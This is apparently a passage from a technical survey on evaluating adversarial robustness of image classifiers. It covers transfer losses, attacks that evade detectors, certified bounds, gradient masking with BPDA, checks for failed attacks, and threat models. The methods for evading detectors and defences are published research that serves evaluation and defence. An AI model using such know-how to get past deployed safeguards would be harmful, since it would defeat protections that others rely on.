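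| Loss | To DenseNet-121, 20 iterations | To DenseNet-121, 300 iterations | To VGG-16, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 13.2% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 27.0% | 42.7% | 29.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 66.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 30.0% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% | 62.4% |

After 20 iterations, all the losses except T = 0.5 are close together. By 300 iterations, the losses that keep increasing the lead are far ahead. All of them have the same ℓ∞ limit, so a larger maximum change cannot explain the gain. The ℓ2 size could still differ, because one attack might push more pixels to the limit than another.

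But changing the loss also changes the direction of the perturbation, which probably matters more than the lead. Weng and colleagues tested a loss that ignores the lead and only reduces the angle between the image's internal features and the target class's weights. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attacks using this loss transferred to DenseNet-121 on 77.2% of images, almost the same as with T = 5, and combining the two gave 82.4%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, the angle loss alone transferred to DenseNet-121 on only 0.5% of images, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss.

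The best T also depends on the surrogate. ResNet-50 does best with T between 5 and 10, while VGG-16 needs a larger value. With a very large T, all classes receive nearly equal weight, so the attack mostly raises the target's logit and does little to lower the logits of its closest competitors.

The gains over the logit loss do not hold everywhere. In a test on Google's image recognition service with 100 images made on four surrogates together, T = 5 achieved the target on 15% and the logit loss on 16%. Another version, which divides the logits by the gap between the top two at each iteration, achieved 12%. That version reached 76.5% with images made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, but only 23% in a separate test where the target was the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. T = 5 reached 58.8% in that separate test.

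### Getting past a detector

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. They considered attackers who know nothing about the detector, those who know its type and training method but not its parameters, and those who know everything about it.

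One of the ten methods adds a class for adversarial examples and retrains the classifier to use it. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of Carlini–Wagner examples made without knowledge of the defence. When the researchers attacked the retrained network directly, the attack always succeeded, and the average ℓ2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another method trains a separate detector, whose output d is positive for a suspected attack. Here the researchers combined the two networks into one classifier with an extra class, whose logit is

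(d + 1) × the classifier's highest logit.

Suppose the target class has the highest logit, 10. If d is 0.1, the extra class has a logit of 11 and wins, so the detector catches the example. If d is −0.2, the extra class has a logit of only 8, and the detector misses the example. Raising the target's logit to 20 would not help while d stays at 0.1, because the extra class's logit would rise to 22. The attack has to lower d as well. An attack that used the combined logits as its objective succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

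For these two detectors, the attacker gained by including the detector in the loss. The attack didn't need a larger lead over the other ordinary classes, and the perturbation grew by only 10% to 13%. These were minimum-norm attacks, so the researchers measured the perturbation size instead of fixing it. An attacker who doesn't know the detector's parameters has to train a substitute and rely on the attack transferring, and going further past the boundary may help with that.

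### When the defence measures the margin

A larger lead directly helps an attack if the defence rejects low-confidence inputs. If a two-class model rejects anything below 90% confidence, the wrong class needs a lead of about 2.2 logits. In the linear example, this raises the required perturbation from 0.5 to 0.94. With logits ten times larger, it rises only to 0.54, so the same threshold gives much less protection.

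*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples, so that a threshold can reject them. The training used only ℓ∞ attacks, but the defence also improved robustness to larger ℓ∞ perturbations and to ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks. An attack that stopped at the boundary would test this defence poorly, because the threshold would reject its examples. The evaluation therefore adapted seven attacks to maximise confidence directly, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 iterations, and counted the worst result across all of them. The margin matters here because the threshold may accept only the more confident of two equally large perturbations.

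*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) detects attacks using the fact that a larger wrong-class margin requires a larger perturbation. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, an attack with perturbation budget ε can achieve a wrong-class margin of at most L·ε − m(x), where m(x) is the original input's margin. In the linear example with ε = 0.6, the limit is 5 × 0.6 − 2.5 = 0.5. The defender does not know the original input or its margin, so the safe rule is to reject every input whose top class leads by less than L·ε, which is 3 in this example. This rule catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also rejects the original input, whose top class leads by only 2.5.

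For ordinary networks L is too hard to compute, so the paper offers two detectors that estimate it locally. The simpler one runs PGD from the received input z, within ε, and ends at a point z′. It estimates L as the fall in the margin divided by ε, and flags the input if

m(z) + m(z′) ≤ estimated L × ε = m(z) − m(z′),

where m measures the lead of the class that the network assigned to z. The condition simplifies to m(z′) ≤ 0. The basic detector therefore flags an input exactly when the defender's own attack can change its label or produce a tie. The second detector also moves from z to a nearby point with a larger margin, to improve the estimate.

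A larger margin gives the attacker little help. If an adversarial example lies within ε of a correctly classified image, then that image is a point within ε of the example that has a different label. A perfect search by the defender would therefore find a label change, however large the wrong class's lead.

The paper tested the detectors with an attack that maximises the wrong-class margin at a fixed ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet with ε = 1, this attack fooled the classifier on 70% of images, compared with 46% for a standard iterative attack. But across four budgets, at most 2.8% of attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded the simpler detector, and at most 0.9% did both against the second detector. On CIFAR-10, none did. Maximising the margin weakened the formal guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, the proof covered the rejection of 83% of standard attacks but only 24% of margin-maximising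 ones. A more thorough estimate of L raised the second figure to 99.5%.

The low evasion rates come with many false alarms. The simpler detector rejected 30% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1 and 93% at ε = 0.5. It flags any image whose classification its own attack can change, so it rejects most clean images within ε of the boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, and it reduced the second detector's false-alarm rate at ε = 0.5 from 94% to 32%. An attacker might do better by looking for points where the defender's ten-step search gets stuck than by maximising only the margin.

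### Surviving noise and compression

A second attack can also recover the correct label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the fact that a minimal perturbation ends just across the boundary from the original class, so a small step back restores the label. The defender does not know the original image, but the gradient usually gives the right direction. The method pushes a flagged input away from its current class until the label changes, then takes the new label as the original one. It needs a separate detector to flag the input first, because on an unaltered image it would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

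Three versions of the method were tested against seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 examples for each combination of attack and dataset. The method restored the original label in 91% to 100% of untargeted examples, and in at least 99% of those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Morimoto and colleagues expect examples further from the boundary to be harder, and the results partly support this. On two of the datasets, the hardest examples came from LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time without using gradients and tends to end further past the boundary. On the third, they came from the fast gradient sign method, whose single step produces larger perturbations than iterative attacks. These attacks differ in both the size and the direction of their perturbations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

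Random noise also undoes examples at the boundary, though less efficiently because its direction is random. Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every input value. The movement towards or away from a straight boundary then has the same standard deviation, however many values the input has. In the linear example, ignoring the limits on input values, an attack with κ = 0 ends on the boundary, so the noise restores the original label half the time. With κ = 5 and the logits multiplied by ten, the attack ends 0.1 past the boundary, and the noise restores the label about 16% of the time. With κ = 5 and the original logits, it ends 1.0 past the boundary, and the noise almost never restores the label.

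Compression is less random and tends to remove fine detail, which can include much of the perturbation. If it shrinks the perturbation evenly, an example 2% past the boundary fails once compression removes more than 2% of the perturbation. In the linear example, a perturbation of 1.5 survives as long as more than a third of it remains, while one of 0.6 needs more than five sixths. Both have a lead of 5 logits on their respective models, so the difference comes from the distance past the boundary.

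On a single model, though, the margin can still show which of two equally large perturbations is more durable. In the original linear example, a perturbation of 0.6 in the best direction ends 0.1 past the boundary and gives the wrong class a lead of 0.5. If its direction is off by 20 degrees, it ends only 0.064 past the boundary and the lead falls to 0.32, so less noise is enough to undo it. An attacker who has used the whole perturbation budget can therefore still gain some durability by maximising the margin.

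## Whether a failed attack shows a robust model

An attack can fail because the model makes no error within the perturbation budget, or because the search missed one. In the second case, the distance the attack reports or the logit margin it leaves is too large, and the model looks more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack offers no way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

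A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classifier's decision. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.5 and a certificate rules out errors below 0.2, the distance to the nearest error lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The lowest margin within a perturbation budget can be bounded in the same way. The margin at any point the attack reaches is an upper bound, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In the 2025 keynote, Biggio presented certified robustness as the ideal, but feasible only in simple cases.

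### Attacks compared with exact distances

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the smallest perturbations that cause misclassification in a network small enough for exact answers. The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. The researchers used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no image within a given distance gets a certain wrong label or returns an image that does. They started from the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack had found and used binary search to determine the smallest possible distance to within 0.001.

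They did this for ten images and nine wrong classes each, under two norms, and again on a copy of the network with adversarial training. Reluplex often ran out of time. These are the averages for the cases it solved:

| Network and norm | Cases solved | Attack's distance | Exact distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
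| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In many cases the attack did worse than the averages suggest, and the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the one it had found. Gradient descent had set off in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. A small first step towards the nearest error fixed this, but random first steps helped little, so restarting from random points may not help in such cases. When the attack did badly for one wrong class on an image, it often did badly for the other wrong classes on that image too.

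The cases Reluplex solved are not typical, because most of them had nearby errors. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 on the solved cases but 0.063 on all 90. The size of the gap on the unsolved cases is unknown.

The same method can test a defence. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks under ℓ∞, adversarial training raised the average exact distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, the increase cannot come from a failure of the attack. In seven of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by an average of 12.8%.

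Later work extended exact comparisons to more networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) either proved robustness or found an adversarial example for every test image on two small networks, giving their exact robust accuracy. On some other networks, the verifier reached its 20-minute time limit before settling every image. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared an exact solver with a strong pool of attacks. The pool's average distance was 4.1% above the solver's on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. The two distances had a strong linear relationship, which an evaluator could use to correct the attacks' overestimates. With the paper's collection of adversarial examples, UG100, others can compare a new attack with the solver's results instead of only with the best attack in a pool.

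### Why certificates are often loose

A verifier looks for the lowest logit margin within the perturbation budget and certifies the image if that margin is positive. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, so many verifiers compute a lower bound that takes less computation. The image is safe if this bound is positive, but it may still be safe if the bound is negative.

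Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both output 2x. The margin is 1 plus the first neuron minus the second. The neurons always cancel, so the true margin is 1 everywhere. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the range of each neuron. Both neurons range from 0 to 2, so its lower bound on the margin is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and it cannot certify the network.

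Branch and bound makes the answer exact by splitting the problem into smaller ones. On each quarter of the input range, the two neurons vary by only 0.5, so the bound rises to 0.5, and the four proofs together cover the whole range. Splitting each input's range into quarters gives 16 pieces with two inputs and more than a million with ten. Verifiers for images usually split on whether individual neurons are active rather than on input ranges, but the number of combinations grows similarly. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the computation that exact methods need in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

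Recent measurements show brackets of very different widths. *FocusBranch* (2026) checks whether an attacker can alter a decision by changing up to ε pixels. It verified 2,799 of 3,189 cases, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per case. It verified 99.8% of cases at ε = 3, 98.8% at ε = 4 and 86.6% at ε = 5. ℓ0 distances are whole numbers, so if a proof rules out changes of up to four pixels and an attack succeeds with five, the distance is exactly five. The paper tested only ε = 3 on the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network because the bounds were already loose there.

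*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares the share of images it can certify under ℓ2 with the network's accuracy under PGD attack. The two figures are nearly equal on two small MNIST networks. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the method certified 61.5% of images. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, it certified more than three times as many images as the older verifiers β-CROWN and BICCOS, which alone would have left a much wider gap between the two figures on the same networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) likewise found that the verifier α-CROWN gave extremely loose bounds under ℓ2 in almost all cases, especially on large networks. Even a simple Lipschitz bound was tighter, because training had kept the networks' Lipschitz constants small.

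*E-Globe* (2026) measures how tightly attacks and certificates bound the lowest margin, rather than the distance. On ten MNIST images with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.1, the relative gap between the fast certificates and the exact answer was up to 9.69. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD's margins were also loose, with gaps often above 0.2, whereas the paper's own search for low margins came within 0.005. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, so a longer attack might have closed much of the gap. The gap also may not affect robust accuracy, because an image with any negative margin counts as lost.

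On networks where the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example has been computed, strong attacks usually come within about 12% of it on average. Most of the gap between the upper bound from attacks and the certified lower bound therefore comes from loose certificates. But these networks are far smaller than the top models on RobustBench, and attacks can mostly use their gradients.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

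Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. One cause is cross-entropy's vanishing gradient, which a different loss can fix. In other cases the defence itself breaks the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens.

Shattered gradients come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. In the curved example from the first section, the margin is 1 − 4x² and x = 0.25. If the model first rounds x up to the next multiple of 0.2, the input becomes 0.4 and the margin is 0.36. Small changes to x don't affect the margin, so the gradient is zero. But once x passes 0.4, it rounds to 0.6 and the margin falls to −0.44, so increasing x by just over 0.15 causes an error.

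The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest choice here is to compute the gradient as if rounding left x unchanged. The slope of the margin at 0.4 has size 3.2, so the linear estimate divides the margin of 0.36 by 3.2 to give a step of about 0.11. The first step moves x to 0.36, where the model's output is still the same, and the second moves it to 0.475, where the model makes an error.

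Random gradients come from defences that randomly transform the image or the network on each run. The gradient from a single run gives a poor direction, so the attacker averages the gradients over many runs. Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a long computation on the image before classifying it. The attacker can use BPDA again, or search only among images that the computation leaves unchanged.

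Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the researchers defeated six of them completely and one partially. These are four of the seven:

| Defence | Type of broken gradient | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
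| Image transformations | shattered and random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Adversarial training with this encoding gave a robust accuracy of 30%, but the network of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't use the encoding, kept 47% at the same perturbation budget. The defence therefore probably made the network less robust while appearing to improve it by more than 30 points. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used during training.

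*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, looked robust to attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under BPDA. A method that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks.

### CLEVER and the estimated Lipschitz constant

CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the model's prediction, without the computation a proof requires. It is the logit margin divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant, which is the highest rate at which the margin changes near the image. This rate is inferred statistically from gradients measured at many random points around the image.

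If the estimated rate is too low, the score is too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows this by adding a rounding step with many levels in front of an ordinary, undefended network. The classifier loses a little precision and is as easy to fool as before. But the gradient is now zero at almost every point, so the network gets the extremely high CLEVER score that a constant function would get. In the rounding example above, the margin is 0.36 and every sampled slope is almost certain to be zero, so the formula puts no limit on the distance, although the error is only about 0.15 away.

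CLEVER can fail even on functions that have a Lipschitz constant, the only kind its defenders might say it is meant for. A function that jumps has no such constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function one. If the ramps cover a millionth of the range of a single input, 1,000 random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing all of them. Goodfellow adds that computers round all numbers, so no program whose output varies at all is strictly Lipschitz, and that CLEVER gives no warning when rounding spoils its estimate.

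*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, so it avoids the saturation that breaks softmax gradients, and that its many samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. It accepts that layers without a derivative remain a concern. The reply addresses defensive distillation and masking close to the image, but not the ramp example, where gradients are masked everywhere. Neurons inside the network can also saturate, even when the output is a logit. An evaluator can still use CLEVER to estimate a bound, but Goodfellow points out that the estimate is not itself a bound.

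### Checks on a failed attack

Some results are impossible if an attack works properly, so they reveal a problem even when nobody knows the true distance. Athalye and colleagues list several checks based on this. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack, and an attack with full access to the model should beat one without gradients. Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. A much larger perturbation budget should give a clearly higher success rate.

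Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks before anyone built a special attack for it. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while attacking it directly reduced accuracy only to 80%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports another sign of a failing attack. The results of APGD on a ballot-reading network did not change steadily as the perturbation budget grew, even though every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

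Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six automatic checks:

- **Missing gradient.** The gradient is zero or its computation fails. The remedy is BPDA.
- **Unstable loss.** The loss varies by at least 10% on average among 100 random points very close to the image. The remedy is to average gradients.
- **Silent success.** The attack found an error but then moved on and returned a correctly classified image. The PGD code in four popular libraries had this fault. The remedy is to keep the best result.
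- **Unfinished search.** The last ten iterations still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The remedy is more iterations or a different step size.
- **Failed transfer.** The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself. The remedy is to attack the full defence.
- **Failure without a limit.** The attack fails even when it may change the image as much as it likes. The remedy is usually a different loss.

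The researchers applied the checks to seven defences, with 100 images each. They repaired each attack according to the checks that failed and compared it with two standard versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss. The table shows the robust accuracies:

| Defence | Original attack | Better APGD version | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
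| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The better version of APGD was enough to defeat four of the seven defences. The other three have noisy, random or missing gradients, and APGD left them with 12% to 51% accuracy. Whether the DLR or cross-entropy version was better depended on the defence. DLR defeated defensive distillation, which kept 99% accuracy under cross-entropy. Deep neural rejection kept 20% under DLR but only 2% under cross-entropy. That defence gives nearly equal scores to unfamiliar inputs, which makes DLR's denominator tiny.

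Some repairs were simple. The original test of the ensemble diversity defense used only ten steps of PGD, and running 100 steps reduced the defense's robust accuracy to zero. K-winners-take-all switches off all but the most active neurons, which makes the loss jagged, so the repaired attack averaged gradients over 2,000 random points. Two checks still flagged problems with this attack, so the defense's true robust accuracy is probably below 9%. None of the checks flagged the attack on an adversarially trained network, which kept a robust accuracy of 48%.

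Pintor and colleagues also ran both versions of APGD on six other published defences, most of them from RobustBench. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each defence, and the researchers call all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for most of them, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still search effectively within 8/255 of it. The result is more worrying for one model that kept 90% robust accuracy, on which the unlimited attack failed for all ten images. The researchers caution that passing all six checks does not rule out a stronger attack.

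### Planting an error for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random images from inside the perturbation budget (usually 999) and one image from its edge.
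2. Run them all through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner images in one class and the edge image in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network. The edge image is an error within the budget, so a good attack should find it or another one.

The new layer's logits have the same range as the old ones, so an attack that fails because of the scale of the logits will fail here too. The researchers also try random guessing. If guessing often succeeds, the planted error is too easy to find and the test provides little evidence about the attack.

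An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which had been broken by later attacks or by the researchers themselves. The test flagged 11 of them. In one case the original attack found the planted error only 4% of the time, which the researchers traced to a layer that kept changing its behaviour during the attack. After they froze the layer and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time. On the real defence, the revised attack cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

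Another defence used a detector, which the original attack ignored. To test attacks on such defences, the researchers plant an error that the detector misses. In a second test, they plant one that it catches and reverse the detector's verdicts. An attack that ignores the detector is likely to fail at least one of these tests. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack, which made images resemble clean ones inside the model, scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

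The test missed two flawed evaluations. One used a sound attack with the wrong labels, so the attack sometimes corrected mistakes the model had already made. The altered network makes no mistakes before the attack, so the test can't detect this fault. In the other case, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke their defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but an attack with a low score can still prove a model vulnerable.

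Verifiers need a similar check, because a failed proof may reflect a weak verifier. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds networks that are mathematically proven to be robust at a given image, rather than networks with a planted error, and tests whether verifiers can prove that robustness. Its settings gradually make the proof harder.

### Attacks that stop too early

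An attack can also fail on a model with usable gradients because it takes too few steps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They added a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes to each encoder and compared 10-step and 200-step PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, each with several restarts and two step sizes. Running the 200-step attack on all the encoders took 41 hours of GPU time, and the 10-step attack took about two.

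Survival is the share of initially correct images on which the true class still scores above its original runner-up after the attack. For the encoder ViT-B/16, survival fell from 60.1% after 10 steps to 8.4% after 200, while for DINO ViT-S/16 it fell by only two percentage points. Survival after 10 steps did not predict how far it would fall (rank correlation −0.006).

The shorter attack contains better information, which Huang and colleagues extract by comparing the drop in the margin with the drop that the gradient predicts. Suppose the true class leads by 3 logits, and the gradient at the original image predicts that the attack can lower this lead by at most 2. A single full step in the predicted direction lowers it by 1.5, and the 10-step attack lowers it by 2.5. The study's three quantities are all fractions of the predicted drop:

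| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin slack | the original margin | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| One-step shortfall | how far the single step falls short of the prediction | (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25 |
| Drift | the extra drop that the iterative attack achieves beyond the single step | (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5 |

Margin slack is the linear estimate of the distance divided by ε. The remaining margin is slack plus shortfall, minus 1, minus drift. In this example, it is 0.25 of the predicted drop, or 0.5 logits, so the attack fails. If 200 steps lower the lead by 3.2 logits, drift rises to 0.85 and the remaining margin falls to −0.1, so the attack succeeds. Only drift changes, because slack and shortfall do not depend on the number of steps.

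The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later fall in survival. The correlation was +0.819 under ℓ∞ and +0.882 on a separate set of 11 encoders. Dividing by the predicted drop cancels the scale of the logits, which differs between encoders. Without this division, the correlation was +0.580. Many of the 42 encoders belong to the same families. Allowing for this gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

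Drift can also separate images that show about the same total drop after a short attack. On some of these images, the single step works about as well as predicted and further steps add little. On others, the single step falls well short of the prediction and further steps make up the difference. Among comparable images on one encoder, 91.7% of the first kind survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of the second kind.

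An evaluator who can run the long attack on only some models could use drift to choose them. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps, and the 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among them. Choosing 11 by survival found five of the 17, and choosing 11 at random would find between four and five on average.

The 200-step result is only an upper bound on robustness. On five encoders, the researchers continued the attack to 500 steps on images that had survived 200. It succeeded on 27.9% of those where a large shortfall and a large drift had cancelled out. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that limiting an attacker to a few thousand iterations is not meaningful, because a model that takes ten times as long to fool is no more robust.

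The study mainly concerns ordinary encoders. Four encoders with robust training showed no fall between 10 and 200 steps at this perturbation budget, mostly because their margin slack was much larger. Drift also does not test for every kind of gradient masking, because the researchers had to leave out images with a zero gradient, for which the predicted drop is zero.

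## Whether either score measures a real threat

Both scores assume that the attacker keeps the norm of the perturbation small. If real attackers have no reason to, neither score measures a real threat, however well the attack works. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found more than fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. They call such problems "toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They exempt some older work on spam and malware, the field that maximum-confidence attacks came from.

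### What real attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they may submit and look for a realistic case of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | none found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
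| Any input that looks ordinary | a disguise that has to fool a face recognition camera without alarming a guard |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | spam or malware |
| Any input at all | a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

A subtle change can help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery. But an attacker who can't keep the change subtle can usually make a larger one or start from a different input. For example, an attacker can crop the picture in an illegal stream because viewers will put up with it.

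The standard example in papers on image attacks is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary input wrong. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, so an attacker who can submit any image would need about 16 tries on average. Many defences against small perturbations lower ordinary accuracy, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others here and argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them.

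The researchers then tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They allowed any change to the background as long as the digit stayed readable, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. In a second test, they drew a line at random across each digit and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Both kinds of change are obvious and have large norms.

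### Norm limits as a minimum test

A month before that paper appeared, Goodfellow (2018) had defended norm limits on other grounds in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Testing a classifier on unusual images requires someone to label each one, which is slow and expensive. An image close enough to a labeled one can be given the same label, so a program can do the scoring. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, and it doesn't matter whether people notice the perturbation. Goodfellow compares the problem to the fruit fly in biology, calling it a clear and difficult subject for basic research but not a model of real-world security. The two papers therefore disagree less about security than about whether the toy problem is worth studying.

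Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within a norm limit a necessary but not sufficient condition, and say researchers still haven't achieved it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe such limits as "tractable but incomplete". They point out that a meaningful test needs some limit, because an attacker without one can usually get past any defence.

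Failing this test is strong evidence against a model. If a perturbation too small to alter the true class changes the model's answer, the model is wrong, whoever made the perturbation. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, because robustness to one kind of change often does not extend to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts. The rankings in an earlier section changed even between norms.

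Passing can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't follow that every system should have to pass. Goodfellow gives an ImageNet example in which a defended model was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. The same calculation can be done for the top CIFAR-10 model, which is right on 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% of attacked ones. It makes fewer errors than a model that gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong only if at least about 8% of inputs are attacks. Since measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, the true break-even point may be higher.

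The minimum test also works only if ε is small enough for the class to stay the same, and a single ε may not be right for every image.

### Equal norms, different images

Goodfellow checked how well each norm separates harmless changes from changes of class on MNIST, leaving out the digit 1. Under ℓ2, the closest two images of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to another 4 moves that image by 4.8, but it still looks like a 4. An ℓ2 limit that allows the noise would therefore also allow some changes from one digit to another. Under ℓ∞, the noise is correctly scored as the smaller change, at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair.

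Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people instead. They recruited 399 participants online and had each of them label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. The last two groups' images had the same or nearly the same perturbation norm. These are the shares of correct labels:

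| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the ℓ0 attack, a member of the team also edited the digits by hand, changing slightly fewer pixels on average than the automatic attack did. People almost always read the hand-edited images as different digits from the originals.

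The other two results depend on large perturbations. Those in Sharif and colleagues' study are twelve times RobustBench's CIFAR-10 limit under ℓ2 and more than three times its limit under ℓ∞. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Their study shows that a norm can fail as a measure of similarity, but not that it fails at the limits now in use.

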